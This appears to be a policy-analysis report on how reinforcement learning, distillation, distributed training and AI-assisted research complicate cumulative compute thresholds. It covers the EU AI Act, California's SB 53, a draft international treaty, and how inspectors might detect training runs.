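AI agents do a growing share of this work, so inference increasingly contributes to model design. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In September, AsiaOne's *Anthropic says its AI model Claude is helping to build the next* (2026) reported the company's claim that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Both figures come from Anthropic, and research may not have sped up as much as code output.

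In November, METR gave an outside assessment of Anthropic's internal research after an 11-week investigation, as described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly through researchers using models as assistants. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but this is much weaker evidence than the benchmark trend.

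METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A rival that tracked only training compute would therefore have had no warning of it. Outsiders also couldn't have tested the unreleased models behind the recent gains. Compute may still have contributed in other ways, because Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That total includes experiments and inference for research agents.

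These findings don't show that Anthropic runs the distillation loop Ord described. An agent can write better training software without any of its text entering the next model's training data. Anthropic also said in June that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's later filing as making the development of such an AI its core business plan, but having that plan would not show that the loop already works.

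If the plan succeeds, research agents could use a very large amount of compute that would still be hard to assign to any model. The 10,000 copies of the reference model considered earlier would use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, about 70% of the compute used to pretrain it. If they spent that year finding a better training method, a cumulative count for the next model would include none of that compute unless the rule also covered research.

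## Why reinforcement learning can be spread over sites and months

A cumulative compute count has to include all the work that went into a model, so someone has to establish which work that is. This is simplest when one large cluster of chips trains the model in a single stretch, as in ordinary pretraining. RL needs much less communication between chips, so a developer can divide it among distant sites. The developer can also break it into phases that each end in a release.

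### What the chips have to exchange

In ordinary pretraining, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a share of every batch. Each group calculates how its share would change the parameters. The groups then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the result so that all copies match before the next step. No group can continue until the slowest has finished. According to Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), one failed chip can stall the whole system.

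In RL, the chips that generate rollouts need the current weights, but distant groups of them don't need to communicate with each other, because each rollout is a separate attempt. These chips send back text and scores. The chips that update the model still average gradients at every step, but there are far fewer of them. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), systems for training across data centres mostly try to reduce gradient traffic among trainers, whereas RL across regions depends on how fast a central trainer can get new weights to scattered generators.

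Suppose the developer of the reference model takes 90 days for each phase. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 15 million, takes a million steps, or one every 8 seconds. A full set of gradients is 200 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so two sites sharing the run would each have to send about 200 gigabits per second for the whole 90 days. RL takes 8,000 steps in the same time, or one every 16 minutes, so sending out 200 GB of new weights at each step takes about 1.6 gigabits per second. The rollouts need even less bandwidth, because the 500 million tokens from one step fill only 2 GB at 4 bytes per token, which the generating sites can return at about 16 megabits per second in total.

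These are averages for a single link, and they leave out several complications:

- Gradients often take 4 bytes per parameter, which doubles the pretraining traffic. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives 128 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters.
- With several generating sites, the trainer has to send the weights to each one or use relays that pass on copies.
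- A transfer that takes the full 16 minutes delays the next rollouts, so a developer that wants fresher ones needs a faster link.
- Some systems return more than text. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the trainer may also need a record of which ones it used, and that record can be much larger than the text.

### Learning from slightly old attempts

Asynchronous systems already train on slightly outdated rollouts, and slow links between sites can put the rollouts several steps behind the trainer. The main example of RL over such links is INTELLECT-2, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained partly on volunteers' chips around the world. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) argue in *INTELLECT-2* that delay does less harm to rollouts than to gradients. A slightly outdated model can still produce solutions worth learning from, whereas an old gradient describes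 how to improve parameters that have since changed.

They tested this on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and kept its answers short, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. With delays of up to four steps, its rewards rose as they did without any delay. Later systems have allowed longer delays. Prime Intellect's next model was INTELLECT-3, for which Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (*INTELLECT-3*, 2025) limited the delay to eight steps and discarded rollouts that exceeded it. In the reference case, eight steps last about two hours.

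How much delay training tolerates depends on the method. In early tests with an eight-step delay, one algorithm's rewards collapsed while another's stayed stable. The method Senghaas and colleagues finally used compares the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model give each token, and ignores tokens where the two differ too much. The system also loads new weights in the middle of a rollout, so the later tokens come from a newer model. Without this, each training step took more than twice as long.

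### Experiments with distant sites

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A central cluster made the updates, and anyone with suitable chips could join to generate rollouts. Sending the 62 GB of weights to all contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Collecting enough checked rollouts took another 22 minutes in a run with short answers and 29 minutes in the main run. The full cycle therefore took 36 to 43 minutes. A training step took 21 or 22 minutes, so a delay of two steps was enough to keep the training chips almost constantly busy.

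Because the contributors were strangers, Prime Intellect also had to check that they had run the right model. Its software did this up to 100 times faster than the contributors generated text. A company that uses its own data centres could skip this step.

The model hardly improved. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME competition and from 64.8 to 64.9 on the 2025 one. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive RL that QwQ-32B had already received.

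The experiments also used little compute. At 22 minutes a step, two weeks allowed about 900 steps of 4,096 rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took 4.5 times as much compute as updates. If the rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, the total would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the RL phase in the reference case. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the arrangement works, but weak evidence that it can produce a much better model.

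Composer 2, a commercial system from March 2026, is better evidence on both counts. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained it from Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active on each token. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the job used GPUs in three regions, and clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts. After every step, the trainer uploaded the weight changes to ordinary cloud storage. Each generating cluster downloaded them separately and needed no direct connection to the trainer.

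Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, compared with 47.3% for Kimi K2.5. On Cursor's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. Some of the gain came from further pretraining on code before the RL phase, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of RL alone. The improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual is uncertain because Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's tests but 73.0% in Moonshot's.

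Cursor also split the work with another company, Fireworks AI, which ran the inference for RL. The practice environments, where the model edited and tested code, ran on ordinary processors in four regions. Counting only Cursor's training cluster or only Fireworks' chips would therefore miss some of the compute used in the RL phase. The separation also made the run harder to interrupt. Cursor reports that many partial or full outages in the supporting services did not bring down the training job.

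INTELLECT-3 is larger than INTELLECT-2, with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, but Prime Intellect trained it on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips. During RL, 16 servers updated the model and 44 generated rollouts. The model scored 88.0 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 82.0 for GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai had trained from the same base. Prime Intellect had also fine-tuned its model on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, so RL doesn't account for the whole gain. All the training and preliminary experiments took two months, or at most about 750,000 chip-hours, less than a tenth of the reference case's RL phase. These results are evidence of what RL can add at that size, but they provide little evidence about the effects of distance.

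### How little data an update can take

Cursor could use ordinary cloud storage because it sent little data. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full copy of a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 terabytes, but the changes from one step fitted into a few gigabytes. RL typically changes each parameter by a tiny amount. In a 16-bit format, many of these changes are too small to alter the rounded value, so most of the weights on the generating chips stay exactly the same.

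In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this to send only the changed parameters and their positions, from which the receiving site can rebuild the new weights exactly. They estimate that the data shrinks about a hundredfold if 99% of the parameters stay the same. In the reference case, that would reduce each transfer from 200 GB to about 2 GB, roughly the size of the text that comes back.

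### Pretraining over slower links

Sites don't have to exchange gradients at every step in pretraining either. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their changes. Google's newest version divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece per step while training continues. If a site fails or falls behind, the others carry on without it, and it catches up later.

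In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used the method of that name to pretrain a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training.

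If the reference case saved as much, its pretraining would need about 0.9 gigabits per second, less than RL needs when it sends the full weights at every step. RL would again need less than pretraining if it sent only the changes to the weights.

| Reference case, 90 days per phase | Average rate for one link |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, exchanging gradients at every step | 200 gigabits per second |
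| Pretraining, with the saving from Google's simulation | 0.9 gigabits per second |
| RL, sending all weights at every step | 1.6 gigabits per second |
| RL, sending only changes, if 1% of weights change | 0.02 gigabits per second |

Models trained with the new method seem to perform about as well as conventionally trained ones, at least at modest sizes. In Google's tests, they averaged 64.1% across benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The tests in the accompanying paper covered models of up to 9 billion parameters. One used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the reference case's pretraining. The paper also cites a 72-billion-parameter model that another group pretrained over the internet in 2026. Google expects the method to compare better as models grow, but a run near 10^25 FLOP would be a much harder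 test.

The method also lets a developer use spare capacity as it becomes available. Google trained a small model on up to four times the usual number of sites for part of a run, keeping total compute the same. This cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for conventional training. Old and new chips could work in the same run, so a developer wouldn't need to find thousands of identical chips in one place.

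### What stays in one place

RL spread across distant sites still depends on a central trainer. In INTELLECT-2, one trusted cluster produced all the updates, and in Composer 2, clusters on two continents generated outputs using weights that the trainer uploaded. The trainer's chips need fast links to one another for the same reason as in pretraining, though low-communication methods might eventually loosen this requirement too.

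This central part can be small. With the utilization figures used earlier, the reference case would need about 3,900 H100s for 90 days of pretraining. The RL phase would need about 3,500 for generation but only about 260 for updates. A 200 GB model doesn't fit on a single H100, so the generating chips can't be scattered one by one, but each copy of the model needs fast links only within its own server. A rule that applied only to large, tightly linked clusters could therefore cover the pretraining run and miss most of the chips used for RL.

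The published experiments don't show that a leading laboratory could spread its largest RL phase this way. Composer 2 comes closest, since it began with a trillion-parameter model and competed with the best programming models of early 2026. A much larger run could be hard to keep stable, with rollouts that take hours and arrive from many places. The volume of data is unlikely to be an obstacle, since it is modest even in the reference case.

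### One base model, several releases

An RL phase has no natural end. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when Prime Intellect stopped, and the company planned to continue training it. To resume, a developer needs the saved weights and some records of the training state, whether the pause lasted a day or six months. Pretraining can stop and resume too, but an RL phase starts from a working model and can produce a better one to release at each stop.

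Different companies can add successive RL phases to the same model, as happened with INTELLECT-2. Alibaba pretrained Qwen 2.5, then used RL to turn a 32-billion-parameter version into QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect trained QwQ-32B further with RL and released the result as INTELLECT-2. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same Qwen base model on reasoning generated by R1 and released it as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The three companies thus produced three reasoning models from one pretraining run.

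Suppose that the developer of the reference model divides its RL into four equal phases over a year and releases a new version after each. Each phase uses 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below the 10^25 threshold if each counts as a new run. If each phase is instead added to all the compute before it, the second version reaches 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the third 1.005 × 10^25, so the third is the first to cross the threshold, even if it is released under a new name.

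The answer is different if the versions branch. The developer could make one version for mathematics and another for programming, each from the original base and each with half of the RL compute. Each version's total would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, although the developer would have used 1.04 × 10^25 in all. It is reasonable for neither model to cross the threshold, because neither gained anything from the other's RL. A rule that adds up successive runs must therefore take into account which version each run started from, as well as who ran it and when.

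Later phases may also add less than earlier ones. Jaghouar and colleagues found QwQ-32B harder to train stably than DeepSeek's model from the same base, and suspect that its earlier RL was the cause. They compared only two models, which also differed in other ways. But further training raised Composer 2's score on Terminal-Bench by more than 14 percentage points. Composer 2 also makes the end of pretraining harder to define, because Cursor resumed pretraining on Kimi K2.5 after Moonshot had released it. A count that stopped at that release would include none of the compute used for the improvement.

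## What laws, a draft treaty and developers' own rules count

The main laws with compute thresholds, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, both count RL and other training after pretraining, although critics often describe existing thresholds as limits on the pretraining run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the AI Act and the revoked American executive order as silent on inference. That is correct for inference at deployment, but the EU does count inference that generates private training data.

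In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team propose a treaty with much lower limits. Their definition of training also names RL.

The table compares the four texts. "Probably" marks a reading of general wording, where the text doesn't mention the item by name.

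| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | RL updates | Rollouts | Synthetic data | Training a distillation teacher | Deployment inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | 10^25 | Yes | Probably | Yes, unless public | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | Probably | Not specified | Not specified | No |
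| Draft treaty | 10^24 per training run, 10^23 per post-training run | Yes | Probably | Not specified | Only as a separate run | No |

### The American definitions

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not specify which phases counted as training, so a developer could have defended either including or excluding the compute used for rollouts, the outputs a model generates during reinforcement learning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

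California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has the same general threshold but a clearer definition. The total includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention rollouts, synthetic data generated before training starts, or the teacher model in distillation. The most natural reading includes rollouts, because RL can't take place without them, but a developer whose software logged only the updates could argue otherwise.

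At 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, the reference case is far below 10^26 however its compute is counted. A model ten times as large in every phase would use 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 1.4 × 10^25 for RL, so it would cross California's threshold only because the law includes RL. If the law counted pretraining but only the updates from RL, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the law would not apply.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had a separate clause covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute to train them cost more than $5 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could cover a student model far below the main threshold without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's.

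### What the European count includes

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, this total includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives more detailed counting rules. Providers, the Act's term for those who put a model on the market, should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They should always count compute that contributes directly to changes in its parameters, including compute for RL updates.

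The annex doesn't mention rollouts, but it covers synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Rollouts are also model-generated text that isn't public, and the developer scores them and discards some, so the same reasoning applies. On this reading, the reference case totals 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold. A developer who objects that the annex doesn't name rollouts would still have to explain why they don't contribute to the model's capabilities.

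Providers may leave out several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other tests that don't improve the model
- research that improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it
- training the teacher in distillation
- training reward models and other auxiliary models
- repeating calculations to save memory during training

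The annex excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run it. Under the general rule, running it should probably count, because the reward model's scores shape the parameters. If a reward model as large as the reference model processed every rollout once, the total would rise to 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How the developer can change the European total

Because of the exclusions, the total depends on how the developer organizes the work. The table applies the annex to variants of the reference case from earlier sections.

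| How the developer works | European count (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| One RL phase after pretraining | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| RL split among six specialists and a final run, with the specialists' weights merged | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same split, with the specialists distilled into the final model | 9.2 × 10^24, plus generating the data | Only if the data takes over 8 × 10^23 |
| Successor pretrained partly on private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
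| The same successor, with the synthetic data published | 9 × 10^24 | No |

The difference between merging and distilling models matters most for RL. The annex counts the compute used to train every model whose weights a developer merges, but excludes the training of teacher models that it distils. The developer of the reference model could therefore do six-sevenths of its RL in specialist models, distil them, and count only the compute for the final run and for generating the specialists' data. DeepSeek trained V3.2 and V4 in roughly this way, though nothing suggests that it did so because of the AI Act.

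The Commission might object that the specialists aren't separate models. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards is further development of that model. But the exclusion for teachers applies even if the teacher and the student are the same model, so the developer would have a good argument too.

The rule on public data leaves another gap. The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish this data from other public text. That reason doesn't apply to text the developer generated itself. If the developer of the successor published its trillion tokens of synthetic data, it could take 2 × 10^24 FLOP off its total without changing the model. But publishing would also give competitors valuable data, which may be enough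 to discourage it.

The exclusion for research may become narrower as AI agents do more of the work. It covers experiments that help only through lessons learnt by people. If AI agents run the experiments and apply the results, the exclusion doesn't clearly apply, and their compute would probably count under the general rule. A year's work by 10,000 copies of the reference model would then add 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to the next model's total. The Commission probably didn't intend this when it wrote the annex, and it has said that the list may change as technology evolves.

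Successive releases are simpler, at least when each builds on the one before. Later development by the same provider belongs to the same model, so splitting the RL phase across four releases doesn't restart the count. The guidelines are less clear about branches, such as separate versions for mathematics and programming. The broad definition of a model suggests adding the RL compute for both versions together, but the rule about compute that contributes to capabilities suggests counting it separately for each.

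### Estimating and reporting the total

The developer has to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts. If it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. A developer that planned the reference case from the start would give notice before pretraining, although the running total wouldn't cross the threshold until late in the RL phase. If it decided to add the RL only after pretraining, it would notify the Commission much later.

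The estimate can be rough, but it should be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. If the developer of the reference model reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be 2.7 × 10^24 higher, which is nearly twice the compute of the RL phase. The margin is for uncertainty, and a developer may not use it to leave out a phase it knows about. Notifications give the total to two significant figures, so the reference case would appear as 1.0 × 10^25.

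Developers may calculate the total from the model's design or from the time its chips were in use. The second method can produce large errors for RL because it depends on utilization. A developer that assumed 30% utilization for the RL phase of the reference case, as in pretraining, when the actual figure was 5%, would report 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the real amount. Calculating from the design doesn't require a utilization figure, but the annex's formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, covers only the updates, so the developer has to add the rollouts separately.

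Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission then considers how far the total exceeds 10^25, along with benchmark scores and other evidence. An excess of only 4% would help the reference model's developer, but strong scores after RL would weaken its case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rules by keeping its count low, although designation depends on the Commission finding out what the model can do.

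These duties apply to models on the EU market, including models a company uses only internally if that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others. A state project that never offers its model in Europe would generally not have to notify anyone.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and its powers have applied to these models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

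### When another company does the RL

Developers often build on models that other companies pretrained. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines use compute as an indicator of such a change, so the company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

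Suppose one company pretrains the reference model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another does the RL with 1.4 × 10^24. The second company uses 16% of the original compute, which is below the one-third criterion (3 × 10^24 FLOP), and the first doesn't have to count work done by someone else. Neither company would have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute, even though the total is still 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is the same as if one company had done everything.

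If the second company can't find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model isn't classed as posing systemic risk, the limit is instead a third of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission generally uses 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for considering a model general-purpose. The RL phase is 42 times the limit, so the second company would become a provider. Publishing the original model's parameter and training-token counts would let the company estimate the original compute, which would raise its limit ninetyfold.

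A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model must document the modification and its training data. The guidelines specify further duties only when the original model already counts as posing systemic risk, in which case the modified version does too. They don't discuss a modification that takes a model from below 10^25 to above it. The annex counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer reuses. This suggests that the new provider should add the original model's training compute to its own, but it can't do that if it doesn't know the original figure.

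The Commission made the limit relative because training the same amount of new data into a larger model takes more compute. It also reasons that the original provider can't foresee the effects of such a large modification. The criterion is meant mainly for the future, since few modifications were that large in 2025. But smaller ones can still matter. The extra training behind o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, so a company that improved another company's model by a similar amount would probably use well under a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission could still find that the model had changed significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

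Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos have proposed a stricter test, under which fine-tuning counts towards the threshold if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. According to Ansari, they also identified three other ways around training thresholds: reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The reference case's RL phase would just count at 16%, but it would fall below the limit, at 7%, if only its updates were included. The RL phase of DeepSeek's R1, which probably took 1% to 3% of its pretraining compute, would also fall below the limit. The lower percentage therefore covers more large RL phases but still misses efficient ones, and it matters more whether rollouts are counted.

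### The objection from industry

Companies objected to several of these ideas during the 2025 consultation on the guidelines. The most detailed objection covered here is *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register that names no author. It accepts training compute as the best quantitative measure for now but asks the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute for synthetic data. The submission argues that developers rarely use an entire generated dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep.

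The final annex largely avoids that problem, because it counts the whole dataset, including what the developer discards. To estimate the compute, the developer needs only the size of the generating model and the number of tokens it produced. This is harder when another company generated the dataset or the developer kept no records for older data. The annex also doesn't say how to divide the compute when several models use one dataset. The objection is much weaker for RL rollouts, because the training system handles every rollout and can easily record its length.

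The submission also opposed a draft proposal to add a modifier's compute to the original model's and apply the 10^25 threshold to the sum. Under that rule, a small company could become responsible for a model with systemic risk by making a tiny change to a model just below the threshold, and companies might avoid safety improvements to stay below it. The modifier might not know the original model's compute either, since developers would disclose it only to regulators. The final section on modifiers omits the proposal. A minimum size for modifications would have excluded tiny changes, but dropping the sum also exempts the RL phase in the example above.

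The submission also asks the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would put the reference case far outside the presumption however its compute was counted. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the existing threshold.

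### A draft treaty with lower limits

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, so their treaty bans large training runs instead of merely requiring reports. The limits are:

- 10^24 FLOP for any training run
- 10^23 FLOP for any post-training run
- 10^22 FLOP for a run without prior approval

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, whether with gradients or with other search or learning methods. It names pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and repeated self-play, and its wording on other methods also covers evolution strategies. Using lower-precision numbers doesn't reduce the count, because the draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

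Scher and colleagues explain the separate limit on post-training by pointing to models that developers built before the treaty. They estimate that by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with openly released weights. A treaty could not stop people from running copies of those released models, but it could stop them from greatly improving them. The draft therefore classes all further training of existing models as post-training. The limit's wording also applies to new models.

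The reference case's pretraining alone takes nine times the compute this treaty permits, so a model that uses a tenth as much compute in each phase is a better test of the limits. Its pretraining takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which the treaty allows with approval. Its RL phase takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP if rollouts count, which exceeds the post-training limit. The updates alone take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit.

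The definition doesn't mention rollouts, but it is better read as including them. They are part of the process that optimizes the parameters, and self-play would make little sense as a form of training without the games the model plays. Data that a developer generates separately and stores for later training is harder to fit into the definition. Stating clearly whether each counts would prevent a dispute between governments over whether a run is permitted.

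The articles on definitions and training limits also contain no rule for adding up successive runs, so the developer could divide the RL phase into two runs of 7 × 10^22 FLOP, each within the limit. Pretraining and RL would together take 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the limit for a single training run, but the draft doesn't apply that limit to the sum. It does forbid governments from splitting up groups of chips to escape monitoring.

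Approval provides some protection, because inspectors from the United States and China would both have to agree to each of the two runs and could refuse the second. The developer could avoid needing approval by dividing the RL into 15 runs, each below 10^22 FLOP. The treaty's hardware limit would slow this down outside monitored facilities, where a group of chips can't exceed the computing capacity of 16 H100s. At the 5% utilization assumed for RL, 16 H100s would need about 146 days for each 10^22 FLOP and more than five years for the whole phase. Spreading the work over many small groups wouldn't be legal, since chips networked to work together count as one group however slow their connection.

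The post-training limit may still be too high for its purpose. The RL phases that produced R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, two strong reasoning models from 2025, probably took no more than about 10^23 FLOP each. With approval, a developer could give an old model an RL phase just as large. Scher and colleagues recognize that methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference would seriously endanger the agreement. They propose restricting AI research partly for that reason, and they would let the treaty's technical body lower the limits for 30 days without waiting for governments to agree.

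The treaty sets no limit on deployment inference, so people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that this works only if the treaty takes effect before a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more intrusive measures.

### Pauses and gates at the companies

Developers have also begun to treat RL as a separate stopping point. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some RL runs in 2026, and in September OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier RL runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

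A gate of this kind doesn't depend on a compute total. For the reference model, it would apply before the first rollout, whereas a cumulative count reaches 10^25 only late in the RL phase. It could apply again before each later phase, however small. That suits RL better than a single threshold does, because the compute used in a phase is a poor guide to how much the phase will add.

The drawback is that the company decides which runs count as frontier runs, what evidence is enough and when to resume. A regulator could set those conditions in law and require the company to submit its safety case. A rival state would find it harder to rely on such a gate, because it would need to know that an RL run was about to start and to trust the judgement that the run was safe.

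## What a rival state or an inspector could detect

A rival state that wants to know whether an RL run has begun can watch from outside, send inspectors to a declared site, or take readings from the chips. Each of these methods gives better evidence than the one before it but requires more cooperation from the state that owns the chips.

### Watching from outside

A large data centre is hard to hide. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Sites of this size have large buildings, substations and transmission lines, and their waste heat shows up in thermal images. Scher and colleagues measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. They consider sites above 100,000 easy to find and think intelligence services could probably locate those with about 10,000. They say it is unclear whether sites with 1,000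 could be found.

The RL phase of the reference case needs roughly 3,600 H100s for 90 days. These would draw about 2.5 megawatts, and it is uncertain whether a rival would find a site of that size. Pretraining needs about 3,900 H100s for the same period and is no easier to spot, unless the developer spreads the RL over several smaller sites. Frontier RL phases are far larger. Reflection used about 10,500 chips, each faster than an H100, for RL on a model much smaller than the leading ones. A rival is therefore more likely to miss a project near the threshold than one at a leading laboratory.

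Scher and colleagues also rate how useful various methods would be to governments checking on one another. The table gives some of their ratings by site size, in H100-equivalents. A dash means they list no use for the method at that size.

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial surveillance | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | – | – |
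| Chip sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| On-site inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

The methods that can detect small sites depend on people and paperwork, and the paperwork is incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is about 28 times the number the reference case's RL phase needs.

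Finding a site doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Telling one phase of AI work from another is harder still. Morrison and colleagues measured chips generating rollouts at about 600 watts each, not far below an H100's 700-watt maximum.

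Suppose a rival watches the reference site for 180 days and sees steady, high power use throughout. There are at least three explanations:

- The developer pretrained the model for 90 days and then served customers. Training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25.
- The developer pretrained the model and then did the RL. Training took 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.
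- The developer pretrained models for the whole period. At 30% utilization, training took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, although this may be the total for two separate models.

Power records alone would do little to distinguish RL from pretraining, because chips draw nearly as much electricity during RL. They perform far fewer operations, however, so an observer who converted energy into FLOP at pretraining rates would overestimate the compute used in the RL phase about sixfold.

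### Declared and undeclared runs

Regulators can get more evidence because they can demand documents. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider two kinds of violation in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A developer may report a run but understate its compute, or it may not report the run at all.

For a declared run, the regulator can compare the developer's compute estimates, one from the model's design and one from its hardware use, with a third based on energy consumption. Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. RL makes this comparison less informative, because a wrong guess about utilization can by itself produce a sixfold gap.

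The comparison is also too coarse for the reference case. Including the whole RL phase raises the total by only 16%, and counting updates but not rollouts lowers it by 8%. Both differences are well within the normal error between methods. A regulator would have to see the training records to establish whether the developer included its rollouts.

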